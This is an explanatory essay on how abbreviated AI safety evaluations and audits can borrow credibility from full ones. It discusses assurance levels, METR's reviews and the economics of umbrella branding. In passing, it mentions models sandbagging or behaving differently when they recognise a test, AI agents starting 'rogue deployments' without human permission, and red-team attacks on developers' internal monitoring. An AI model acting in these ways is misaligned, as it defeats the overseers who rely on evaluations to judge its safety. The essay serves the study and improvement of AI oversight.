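# When abbreviated safety evaluations borrow credibility from full ones

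## What counts as an abbreviated safety evaluation

In an AI safety evaluation, people examine an AI system, or the company that builds it, to find out whether the system could cause serious harm and whether the precautions around it would work. They may look for dangerous abilities, such as planning cyberattacks, or bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. Developers evaluate their own models before release. Outside groups also run evaluations, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents.

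A safety evaluation can be two weeks of giving a model test problems, a careful reading of one chapter in a company's report, or a long study of the company's internal records. An abbreviated evaluation has less time, access, scope or checking than the fullest one available from the same body or the field as a whole. That fullest one is the full evaluation, even though it may have large gaps of its own.

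Abbreviated evaluations can be honest and useful, and can use few resources. But readers may trust them as much as the full versions because both have the same respected name. Borrowed credibility is the gap between the confidence readers place in an evaluation and the confidence the work supports. Measuring that gap requires knowing what the evaluators did, and the field's usual terms are a poor guide to that.

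### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four terms in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a more demanding assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, they also require the auditor to be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

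Certification differs from an audit in what the public sees. In economics, a certifier is any body that checks quality and tells buyers the result, including rating agencies and auditors. In a certification, that body declares that a product or organisation meets a standard, and the buyer usually sees only a pass or a mark, such as the Underwriters Laboratories safety mark on electrical goods. The buyer cannot tell from the mark alone whether it followed a long audit or a short check of paperwork.

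A model card, or system card, is a document in which a developer describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute a passage, but the developer decides what goes into the rest.

Assurance is the confidence that an assessor's conclusion gives to other people. Outside AI, reviewers and auditors commonly offer two levels of it. An assessor giving limited assurance carries out a restricted set of checks and reports finding nothing wrong. In accounting, this amounts to saying "nothing came to our attention that suggests these accounts are wrong". Reasonable assurance requires more evidence, and the assessor states positively that the information is right in all important respects, which in accounting amounts to "in our opinion these accounts are right". A hurried reader may confuse the two, but a limited assurance conclusion can be true even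 when there are problems in the areas the assessor didn't check.

### What evaluators cut when they cut an evaluation

The most visible way to abbreviate a safety evaluation is to give testers less time. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days. A short window limits elicitation, the work of drawing out abilities that a model does not show at once. Developers also keep adjusting their models and the software around them after testing ends, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A single test therefore provides less assurance than continuous monitoring, even if both take the same number of hours.

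What testers can examine depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they send inputs to the model and read its outputs, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). Gray-box access adds some of the model's inner workings and records. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Developers may also grant access between these levels. For example, they may let testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or supply a version with the safety filters off, which testers need to learn how bad the worst case could be. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user.

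Scope is harder for a reader to judge, because an evaluator can examine one model thoroughly and still learn little about the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term abstraction error for the mistake of treating a part as if it stood for the whole, and they describe four forms of it:

- A company's public model behaves well, while a riskier model runs inside the company and no outsider tests it.
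- The company changes the filters, tools or instructions around a model after the test, so that the product in use is no longer the one the evaluators saw.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window gains the power to carry out long chains of actions.
- The company guards its public product carefully and leaves the model's weights exposed to theft. A thief can then run the model with none of the public safeguards.

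In each of these cases the evaluator's finding about the part may be perfectly true.

A company's statement becomes an evaluator's own finding only when the evaluator checks it independently. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, it relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also drew on its own earlier research and ran a small number of tests itself. The 212 scores are broad evidence, but they are not independent because they came from Anthropic.

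Evaluators can also do thorough work and publish little of it. They withhold some details because they are trade secrets or would help criminals, and they never write up others. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit outside testers' methods and sometimes their names. Readers then cannot tell a deep assessment from a shallow one, since either may be reported in a single reassuring line.

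An evaluation can be abbreviated in one way and not in others. METR's *Updates* list an exercise from March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise was short and narrow, but the tester worked on internal systems that no customer can reach. Calling it either "light" or "deep" would be partly wrong, so a useful label has to name what the evaluators left out.

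### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that combines these dimensions into four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At higher levels, the auditor needs more time and access and takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe the costs below as very uncertain estimates, and their dates for the upper two levels assume that serious investment begins soon.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Rough cost | Feasible, as seen in January 2026 |
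|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some non-public information about it | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; internal safety documents; samples of logs; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
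| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a single organisation or a small team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities and does some red-teaming, or attacking the system as an adversary would. It also reads documents the company provides and interviews key staff. These auditors can catch abilities that show up under standard test methods, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring mismatches between the company's policies and its paperwork. They will probably miss abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out. They cannot tell whether staff follow the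 written procedures, and they cannot detect an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment, because they take the company's statements largely at face value. The example conclusion for this level, worded in the usual form for limited assurance, is that in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". If somebody quotes it without mentioning the three weeks and the API, it sounds as if the auditors found the system safe.

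AAL-2 auditors still use company documents for orientation, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test. Work at this level can expose negligence, selective reporting of favourable results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas the auditors sampled. The auditors may miss problems elsewhere in the company, a hidden training run, or a sophisticated fraud. The example conclusion is now worded positively, with the auditors stating that they reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for this particular deployment.

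AAL-3 audits require a different budget from AAL-2 audits and a different attitude. Auditors at the two lower levels look mainly for error, while those at AAL-3 and above also look for deceit. Several accredited auditors stay with the company for years, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body can inspect their work. They track where the company's computing power goes, so that a large undisclosed training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. In the sample conclusion, the auditors state that they have continuous sight of all major training runs and deployments, and that the computing records confirm there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. Such an audit should expose most concealment and corner-cutting, but it could still be defeated by deception good enough to corrupt the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties, or tampering in the hardware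 supply chain.

AAL-4 draws on arms control, where states verify the conduct of other states they do not trust. Several audit teams, chosen independently of one another, would make unannounced inspections and test hardware samples, sometimes destroying them. Employees could earn bounties for revealing computing power that the company had not declared. In the example conclusion, hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need something like this to verify an agreement on AI safety. Only wholly new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography, should defeat an AAL-4 audit.

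Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale, as the peak of practice in AI when they wrote. They concede that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. They recommend that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1, and that the leading few aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

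That choice fits poorly with the paper's own definition. The paper requires "deep" access for a frontier AI audit and says that auditing in this sense does not yet exist, yet it counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many listed authors work at METR, though authorship does not commit any of them to every claim in it. The label "AAL-1 audit" therefore applies a word that the paper defines as requiring deep access to the lowest of its four levels. "Full evaluation" also has to be a relative term, because as of January 2026 the best available outside work in AI had reached only that lowest level.

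### One evaluator, many products

METR's work varies widely, though it all carries the same name. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although developers give it access to models and let it use them for free. Its public list of model evaluations, which covers only one part of its work, has fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026. METR labels twelve as partnerships with developers and three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, as work without company involvement.

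The abbreviated evaluation that readers see most often is the summary of a pre-deployment test. METR tests a model shortly before release and publishes a brief account, and for several Anthropic models the same text appears in the system card. METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly, to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

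The depth varies even within this one product. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and a separate research task, and described the set as the minimum for quickly getting an upper limit on the model's abilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer, OpenAI, gave METR more to work with: the model's raw chain of thought, updated answers to a questionnaire, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) refers readers to a separate assessment for the broader picture, which drew on "much more internal information".

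Reviewing one section of a company's risk report is a different kind of work. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic risks from its models are low. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is more than sixty pages long and rests on eight main claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

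Sixteen days later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The title follows the same pattern and the review covers the same report, but the work was much deeper because the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Both reviews state their basis near the top, but a reader who sees only the two titles in a list or footnote would assume that METR had done the same kind of review twice.

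METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to the launch of any one model. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls its own exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far.

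METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research. The second of the two section reviews was part of the same project. METR had more access for this project than for any of its other work to date, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also lists a review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring by a METR staff member and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research.

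By the assurance levels, ten business days of testing through an API is at the lower edge of AAL-1 or slightly below it, while the high-access assessment of Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. That assessment is therefore METR's full evaluation of a single company, and the *Frontier Risk Report* is its full evaluation of the industry. The pre-deployment summaries and the first section review are abbreviated by comparison. A reader told only that "METR evaluated the model" can't tell which of these took place.

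### Long cards, short cards and cards about cards

Developers' own documents vary just as widely in size. Page counts depend on layout and the number of charts, so word counts give a fairer comparison. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 model and system cards containing roughly 476,000 words, or about 21,600 per document. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which implies that the model cards are much shorter. Anthropic's documents were the longest on average. An average system card takes about two hours to read at an ordinary pace.

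These figures are not a ranking of care, because a card's length is little indication of how deep the testing went. A long card probably describes more tests than a short one, and it gives outsiders more to criticise. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6, released by xAI in August 2026, was the first Grok model to come with an extensive card, which is a real improvement on publishing nothing.

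One reason is that the cards serve different purposes. Campsie and colleagues found that some concentrate on capability benchmarks while others give far more room to safety tests, model behaviour or the decision to release. Some contain dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful. Two developers can report the same benchmark but use different versions, tools or settings. Many tests have also become so easy that the best models all score near the top, and another page of results adds almost nothing. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. Extra pages don't fix this, and fifty tests with this weakness may be less useful than five without it.

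The length of an evaluation also doesn't show how independent it is, because a developer can double the length of its internal results without adding any outside checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with an executive summary that covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards, and the model's conduct as an agent. The summary gives one sentence to outside testing of whether the model could do the work of Anthropic's researchers, reporting that it agreed with the company's own conclusion.

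A deep assessment can even produce a shorter public report than a shallow one, because the company may withhold the evidence, while a shallow assessment's report can fill many pages with standard tables. METR's account of its test of Claude Mythos 5 is only a few paragraphs long, and the test involved little work. The executive summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* is also brief, but it summarizes a study of four companies. To tell such cases apart, readers need to know how long the evaluation took, what access the evaluators had, what they covered and what checking was done, all of which can be stated in a few lines.

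Because the long cards are so hard to read, other people have begun to summarise them. Campsie and colleagues cite the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's analyses of individual cards, some of them as long as books, as a sign of how hard the originals are to interpret. In September 2026 they published much shorter summaries of their own, in which they tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon trading card. The set, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 cards for models from nine developers. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a capability score of 99, results from individual benchmarks, and a short description of the model as capable of advanced mathematics but still leaving much work unfinished in tests of business processes. It is also labelled "28k words", apparently the length of the document it condenses.

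A card like this involves no new testing. It summarizes an evaluation, whereas METR's ten-day test is itself an abbreviated evaluation, and the two can mislead in different ways. A summary card may omit the original's qualifications even if the underlying work was thorough. With a short test, the evaluators never gathered the missing evidence, so readers can't find it in any document. Free Systems at least invites its users to look for gaps in what developers report, and anyone who doubts a trading card can check the system card. Only the developer and its chosen evaluators can go back to the tests themselves.

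## The case that a trusted name makes a light check look rigorous

People who buy or regulate AI products may never read how an outside group tested those products. They often see only that a respected evaluator looked at the model and found no serious danger. On this view, an abbreviated evaluation gets nearly as much trust as a full one because the two look the same to most people who rely on them.

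A light check can come to look rigorous without anyone lying, because a journalist or a sales team can repeat an evaluator's conclusion and leave out its stated limits. Readers who lack the time or skill to judge a test have good reason to rely on the evaluator's record. The developer also has reason to prefer the light check, which costs less and is less likely to turn up a problem that delays a release.

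### Two checks with the same verdict

To see how much credibility a light check can gain in this way, suppose that one AI system in five is unsafe and that evaluators offer a full check and a quick check. Safe systems always pass both. The full check catches 90% of unsafe systems and the quick check catches 40%. These numbers are hypothetical.

If p is the share of systems that are unsafe and d is the share of unsafe systems that a check catches, then the chance that a system is unsafe after passing is:

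p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The remaining risk is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%, after passing the full check and 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or 13.0%, after passing the quick one. Passing the quick check still lowers the risk from 20%, but leaves it more than five times as high as passing the full check does.

Now suppose that there are 1,000 systems, that half get each check, and that the public sees only the word "pass".

| | Full check | Quick check | Both together |
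|---|---|---|---|
| Systems checked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Safe systems that pass | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Chance that a passed system is unsafe | 2.4% | 13.0% | 8.0% |

Readers who know all these figures but cannot tell which check a system had should assign every pass a risk of 8.0%. That is correct for the 870 passes overall, of which 70 are unsafe, but wrong for each group. These readers expect 37 unsafe systems among the quick passes, where there are 60, and 33 among the full passes, where there are 10. The credibility that the quick check borrows from the full one makes its passes look five percentage points less risky than they are, while the full check's passes look more than three times as risky as they are.

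These errors can change decisions even though they cancel out. A hospital that will accept a risk of up to 5% turns away all 870 systems, including 410 that meet its standard. A bank that will accept up to 10% admits all 870, including 460 that do not meet its standard.

Other readers may assume that every pass came from the full check. They assign 2.4% to all 870 systems and expect about 21 unsafe ones, less than a third of the true number. The quick check's borrowed credibility is now 10.6 points, and the full check loses no credibility. Unlike the readers who averaged, these readers are too confident overall. A clear label would correct the averaging readers at once, but it wouldn't help trusting readers who never look at it. It might also attach a stigma to the lower tier.

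The averaging case also tends to get worse, because a developer that receives the same credit for either check has little reason to pay for the full one. When nine in ten systems get the quick check, the correct figure for an unlabelled pass rises to 12.1%, and developers still paying for full checks get almost nothing for the extra expense.

Developers may also know something about how safe their own systems are, and those with doubts have the most to gain from choosing the check that misses more. Suppose that 30% of the systems sent for the quick check are unsafe, against 10% of those sent for the full one. A system that passes the quick check then has a 20.5% chance of being unsafe, slightly higher than the chance for an unchecked system picked at random.

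### What a shared brand tells buyers

Economists have studied a similar problem in umbrella branding, the practice of selling several products under one brand. They use models to explain why buyers can rationally trust a new product because of an old one. These explanations depend on what buyers can observe, which is where safety evaluations differ most from ordinary goods such as cameras or toothpaste.

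Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, treats an established name as a bond, something valuable that its owner stands to lose. A firm uses the name of a familiar product to launch an experience good, meaning a product whose quality buyers discover only by using it. If buyers then find that the new product is bad, they may conclude that the old one is bad too. A separate name would leave open the possibility that one of the firm's products is good. If the bond is large enough, putting the old name on a poor product can therefore cost the firm more than it brings in, which gives buyers reason to believe the name.

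Wernerfelt's original model also required a shared name to cost more than a new one. In *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (2012), Wernerfelt admitted to having "never liked" this assumption, since practitioners commonly say the opposite. But sharing a name also has downsides for the old product, including the risk to its reputation, and Wernerfelt still thought the data favoured some version of the signalling explanation. In a commentary in the same exchange, the marketing scholar Kevin Lane Keller reports a less favourable result from Sridhar Moorthy, that brand extensions can signal quality but probably only in highly constrained situations.

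Cabral (2000), in *Stretching firm and brand reputation*, drops the extra cost and makes the stronger assumption that everything a firm sells has the same fixed level of quality. Only the firm knows that level, but buyers know it is the same for all the firm's products. They also see how each product performs, which is an imperfect guide to quality. The firm sells its first product, launches a second under the old name or a new one, and then sells the first product again.

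When a firm sells a second product under the name of its first, a good record for the first raises what buyers will pay for the second. Cabral calls this the direct reputation effect. The second product's performance then changes what buyers will pay for the first, which is the feedback effect. Better firms are more confident that the second product will perform well, so they are more willing to risk the old name on it. Buyers who understand this think better of any firm that does so, which is the signalling effect.

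The feedback can be severe. Take the version in which quality and performance follow bell curves, with average quality at zero and equal spread in both. If the first product performs at +2, buyers estimate the firm's quality at +1, because they allow for luck. If a second product under the same name then performs at −2, their estimate falls to zero and the firm's good reputation has gone. (This leaves aside anything buyers infer from the decision to share the name.)

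Whether a firm runs that risk depends partly on where its profits come from. Cabral finds that, among firms of equal quality, those with the best reputations put their existing name on a new product when it brings in most of the profit. When the new product is a sideline, they keep their name off it to protect the main business. An evaluator whose main business was quick tests would thus have more reason to exploit its name than one that ran a few alongside deeper work. The comparison is loose for a nonprofit such as METR, though a nonprofit may still value continued access and influence.

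Of Cabral's assumptions, equal quality fits evaluations worst. METR deliberately did less in its short tests, so a reader cannot infer that they are as likely as its high-access assessments to catch a dangerous system. The reader may reasonably infer from the high-access assessments only that METR's staff are skilled and honest in the short tests too. Cabral notes that the main results still hold if the two quality levels are closely related but not identical. However, a quick check that catches 40% of unsafe systems and a full one that catches 90% may still be too far apart.

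A firm's quality need not be fixed. Rasmusen (2016), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, considers firms that can choose to cheat in any period. Buyers cannot see quality before they buy, but all of them learn it by the end of the period. Suppose a good version of a product costs $150 to make, a bad version costs $100, and the interest rate is 10% a year. By Rasmusen's formula for competing firms, the price has to be at least $155 to keep them honest. At that price, earning $5 a year indefinitely by staying honest is worth $50 today, the same as earning $55 once, at the end of the year, by cheating.

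The price needed to keep firms honest depends heavily on how quickly buyers discover cheating. If buyers took five years, the cheating firm would collect its $55 five times, and the price needed would rise to about $181. If they never discovered it, no price would be enough.

When a firm sells two products under one brand, buyers who catch it cheating on one stop trusting both. The firm therefore risks its profit on the first product if it cheats on the quality of the second. Rasmusen shows that this works only for a firm with a monopoly on at least one product, because competition leaves other firms with no spare profit to lose. An evaluator that alone has deep access to developers may be in roughly that position, but one of many firms selling similar audits probably isn't.

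There is evidence that one product's failure can hurt others under the same brand. Cabral cites Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), who found that when the US Food and Drug Administration recalled a dangerous drug, the maker's share price fell by more than the lost profits on that drug could explain. Sullivan (1990) found that 1986 reports of sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000 also reduced demand for the Audi Quattro. Erdem (1998) estimated that toothpaste and toothbrushes under one brand affected each other, though only slightly. Rasmusen cites Swaminathan and colleagues (2001), who used supermarket scanner data to study a food company that put its brand on a new product. After the product failed, people who already bought the parent brand bought less of it.

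In all of these cases, buyers could learn that something had gone wrong from a recall, a news story or using the product in their own kitchens, but readers of a safety evaluation often have no way to find out. An unsafe system may do no visible harm for years, or the developer may change its safeguards after the test, so that nobody can tell whether the evaluators missed the problem. A narrow scope protects the evaluator's reputation further. If the harm comes from something outside that scope, the evaluator can truthfully say it never examined that part, even though readers may have taken the evaluation as a reason to trust the whole system.

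Other models more directly support the suspicion that a shared name can mislead. Miklós-Thal (2012), in *Linking reputations through umbrella branding*, concludes that a common brand can credibly signal that the quality of two products is linked, but cannot certify that it is high. Hakenes and Peitz, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, likewise find that a firm using one brand may still sometimes choose to sell low-quality products.

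*A Model of Brand Architecture Choice*, which compares one shared brand with several separate ones, is the closest match to an evaluator with several tiers. In the model, a shared brand is best when the products draw on similar abilities and their markets are not too closely related on the buyers' side. When the products are close in both respects, the firm is tempted to let one rely on the other's reputation, and separate brands can commit it to investing in each. Quick and full evaluations are very close in both respects, because the same staff produce them and often the same people read them. An evaluator might therefore best protect its full evaluations by giving its quick ones another name.

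### Who makes the argument about AI

The best-known label for this argument, "audit washing," comes from Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022). The paper compares it to greenwashing, in which a company claims credit for environmental work it has not done. A weak audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company is obeying laws and norms, and it may excuse the harms it was supposed to prevent. Goodman and Trehu therefore want any audit requirement to specify who does the auditing, what they examine, why, and how.

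Audit washing is a broader charge than borrowed credibility. It covers a worthless audit by an unknown firm as well as a limited but competent check that readers overrate because of who did it. Minimum standards would rule out the worthless audit, while the competent check may need only an accurate description.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) go further in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, arguing that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful". They think a company's internal audits easily become safety-washing, and that industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They consider external audits better, but only if backed by credible standards. The worked example shows how a competent check could do harm. A quick pass is informative, but a reader who treats it as a full pass ends up with a worse estimate than the evidence allows, and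 may stop looking for other evidence.

The argument applies to the voluntary accord with large AI companies that the White House released on 29 September 2026, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves these companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Their minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later, and the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could therefore announce an auditor's name well before anyone knew what the auditor would examine.

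In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, imagines a developer hiring an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If major risks lie outside that scope, customers "might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system". Desai also notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with work of very different rigour. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and reports that clearly state their scope and limits.

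Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and stricter qualifications would probably help it against cheaper rivals. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, openly raises the same concern in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The averaging case predicts this undercutting, since buyers who cannot see the difference in depth choose the cheaper check. The firms' commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, and they know the market from the inside. But Desai's customer is hypothetical, and a warning that customers might misread a report doesn't measure how many do.

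Critics who don't sell audits raise similar problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. This is evidence that a narrow audit can achieve little, but it doesn't show whether job applicants or employers believed the audits were thorough.

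### What the view has to show

This view is right only if readers place more confidence in a light evaluation than the work supports. Their trust in a respected name doesn't establish that, because the name may be good evidence of skill and honesty. An experiment could hold the verdict constant, vary the name and the depth of the work, and test whether readers adjust for depth when they have the chance. It would need to ask about full evaluations as well as light ones. If readers underrate the full evaluation, they are probably averaging over the two kinds, and a visible label showing the depth should help them. If they judge the full evaluation correctly and give the light one the same score, they are assuming that every pass came from a full evaluation.

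The light check must also miss substantially more than the full one. The example assumes a large gap, with detection rates of 90% for the full check and 40% for the light one. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, the risk after a pass would be 9.1% for the full check and 11.1% for the light one, so confusing the two would do little damage.

An evaluator also has a strong reason to prevent the confusion itself if the public can trace failures back to light checks and it loses business or standing when that happens. The view that a trusted name makes a light check look rigorous is therefore most plausible where failures are slow to appear or hard to attribute. Even there, supporting it would require cases in which a buyer, an official or a developer relied on a light evaluation and would have decided differently if they had known how little work went into it. One place to look for such cases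 is the brief outside testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

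## The case for openly labelled levels of evaluation

A quick evaluation is less informative than a full one, but a full one is often unavailable. In the worked example, passing a quick evaluation lowered the probability that a system was unsafe from 20% to 13%. Defenders of lighter evaluations think buyers and officials should have this information, provided the evaluator says plainly how much work went into it. On this view, an evaluator can offer several levels of depth, or tiers, under one name without misleading anyone. A rule that allowed only full evaluations would leave many systems with no outside evaluation.

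### What full evaluations cost

Thorough testing of an AI agent is expensive even before anyone interviews staff or reads internal documents. Running nine models through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That covered only one run of each combination, which is a weak guide to how an agent will behave. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Budgets now tend to limit universities, journalists and government AI safety institutes before technical skill does.

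Some tests lose little when evaluators shorten them. Researchers cut one benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. With older question-and-answer benchmarks, they could often reduce the computing a hundredfold and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent tasks, the best comparable reduction is a factor of two to three and a half. A ranking is also easier to preserve than a safety finding, because the dropped questions may be the ones that would have revealed a model's one dangerous ability.

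Money is a weaker excuse for the largest developers. The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would add one or two percent to that.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. People who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity are especially rare. Brundage and colleagues add that many experts own shares in AI companies, and that excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. They suggest training graduate students and other academics to fill the gap. They also warn that demanding more than auditors can supply encourages corner-cutting. If a government required AAL-2 audits of every model next month, it might get AAL-1 work with an AAL-2 label,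 which would be worse than AAL-1 work labelled as AAL-1.

### Matching depth to risk

Brundage and colleagues think a lower assurance level may suit cases where a mistaken audit would do less harm, since the extra assurance might not be worth its cost. They would use higher levels for risks that worry people more, or where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. This supports light audits of modest systems, but it is a poor defence of using them for the most advanced models, whose developers are racing to release them.

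The Frontier Model Forum calls its version of this idea "fit-for-purpose" assessment. An outside assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating selected tests or reviewing the methods and reasoning. The assessor may also use its own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near or past one might also need independent testing.

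This reserves scarce experts for the models that need them most, but somebody has to estimate how far a model is from the threshold. In the Forum's account, that estimate begins with the developer's internal tests. If those tests fail to draw out a dangerous ability, the developer may conclude that its model needs only light outside scrutiny, which may then miss the same ability.

Evaluators can reduce this danger by choosing a light test that errs towards alarm. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, start from the European Union law principle that a requirement must serve its purpose, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefits. They propose beginning with light tests and moving to demanding ones if the results are unclear or suggest higher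 risk.

Their example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of their three tests, shows the model the section of code containing a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed without it. Passing is only a weak sign of danger, so evaluators then move on to BountyBench or CyberGym. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, while CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

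Such a screen could reduce the number of unsafe systems left in use. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and that evaluators have the staff for 590 full checks, each of which catches 90% of unsafe systems. If they choose the 590 at random, about 82 unsafe systems go unchecked and the full checks miss another 12, leaving 94 in use. If they first give all 1,000 an easy screen that flags 95% of the unsafe systems and half of the safe ones, it flags 590 systems, 190 of them unsafe. The screen misses 10 unsafe systems and the full checks miss 19, leaving 29 in use.

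Of the 410 systems the screen clears, 2.4% are unsafe, the same share as after a full check in the earlier example. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that a light check can deserve as much confidence as a full one if its mistakes are mostly false alarms. The earlier quick check instead missed 60% of unsafe systems. A label that gives only the number of days spent would not distinguish the screen from that quick check.

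Testers get this benefit only when the model is really trying and they have prompted it well. Otherwise, failing an easy task may be weak evidence of what the model can do. The strongest models also pass many simple tests, so a screen will send most of them on to the more intensive stage and save less work than it does with weaker models.

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, advises evaluators to start with the decision they hope to inform. They should ask who will make that decision and which results would change the next step. They can then use light tests to see whether deeper work is worthwhile, and should state the limitations in their report. By this standard, a two-week test is wasted effort if the developer would release the model whatever the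 result.

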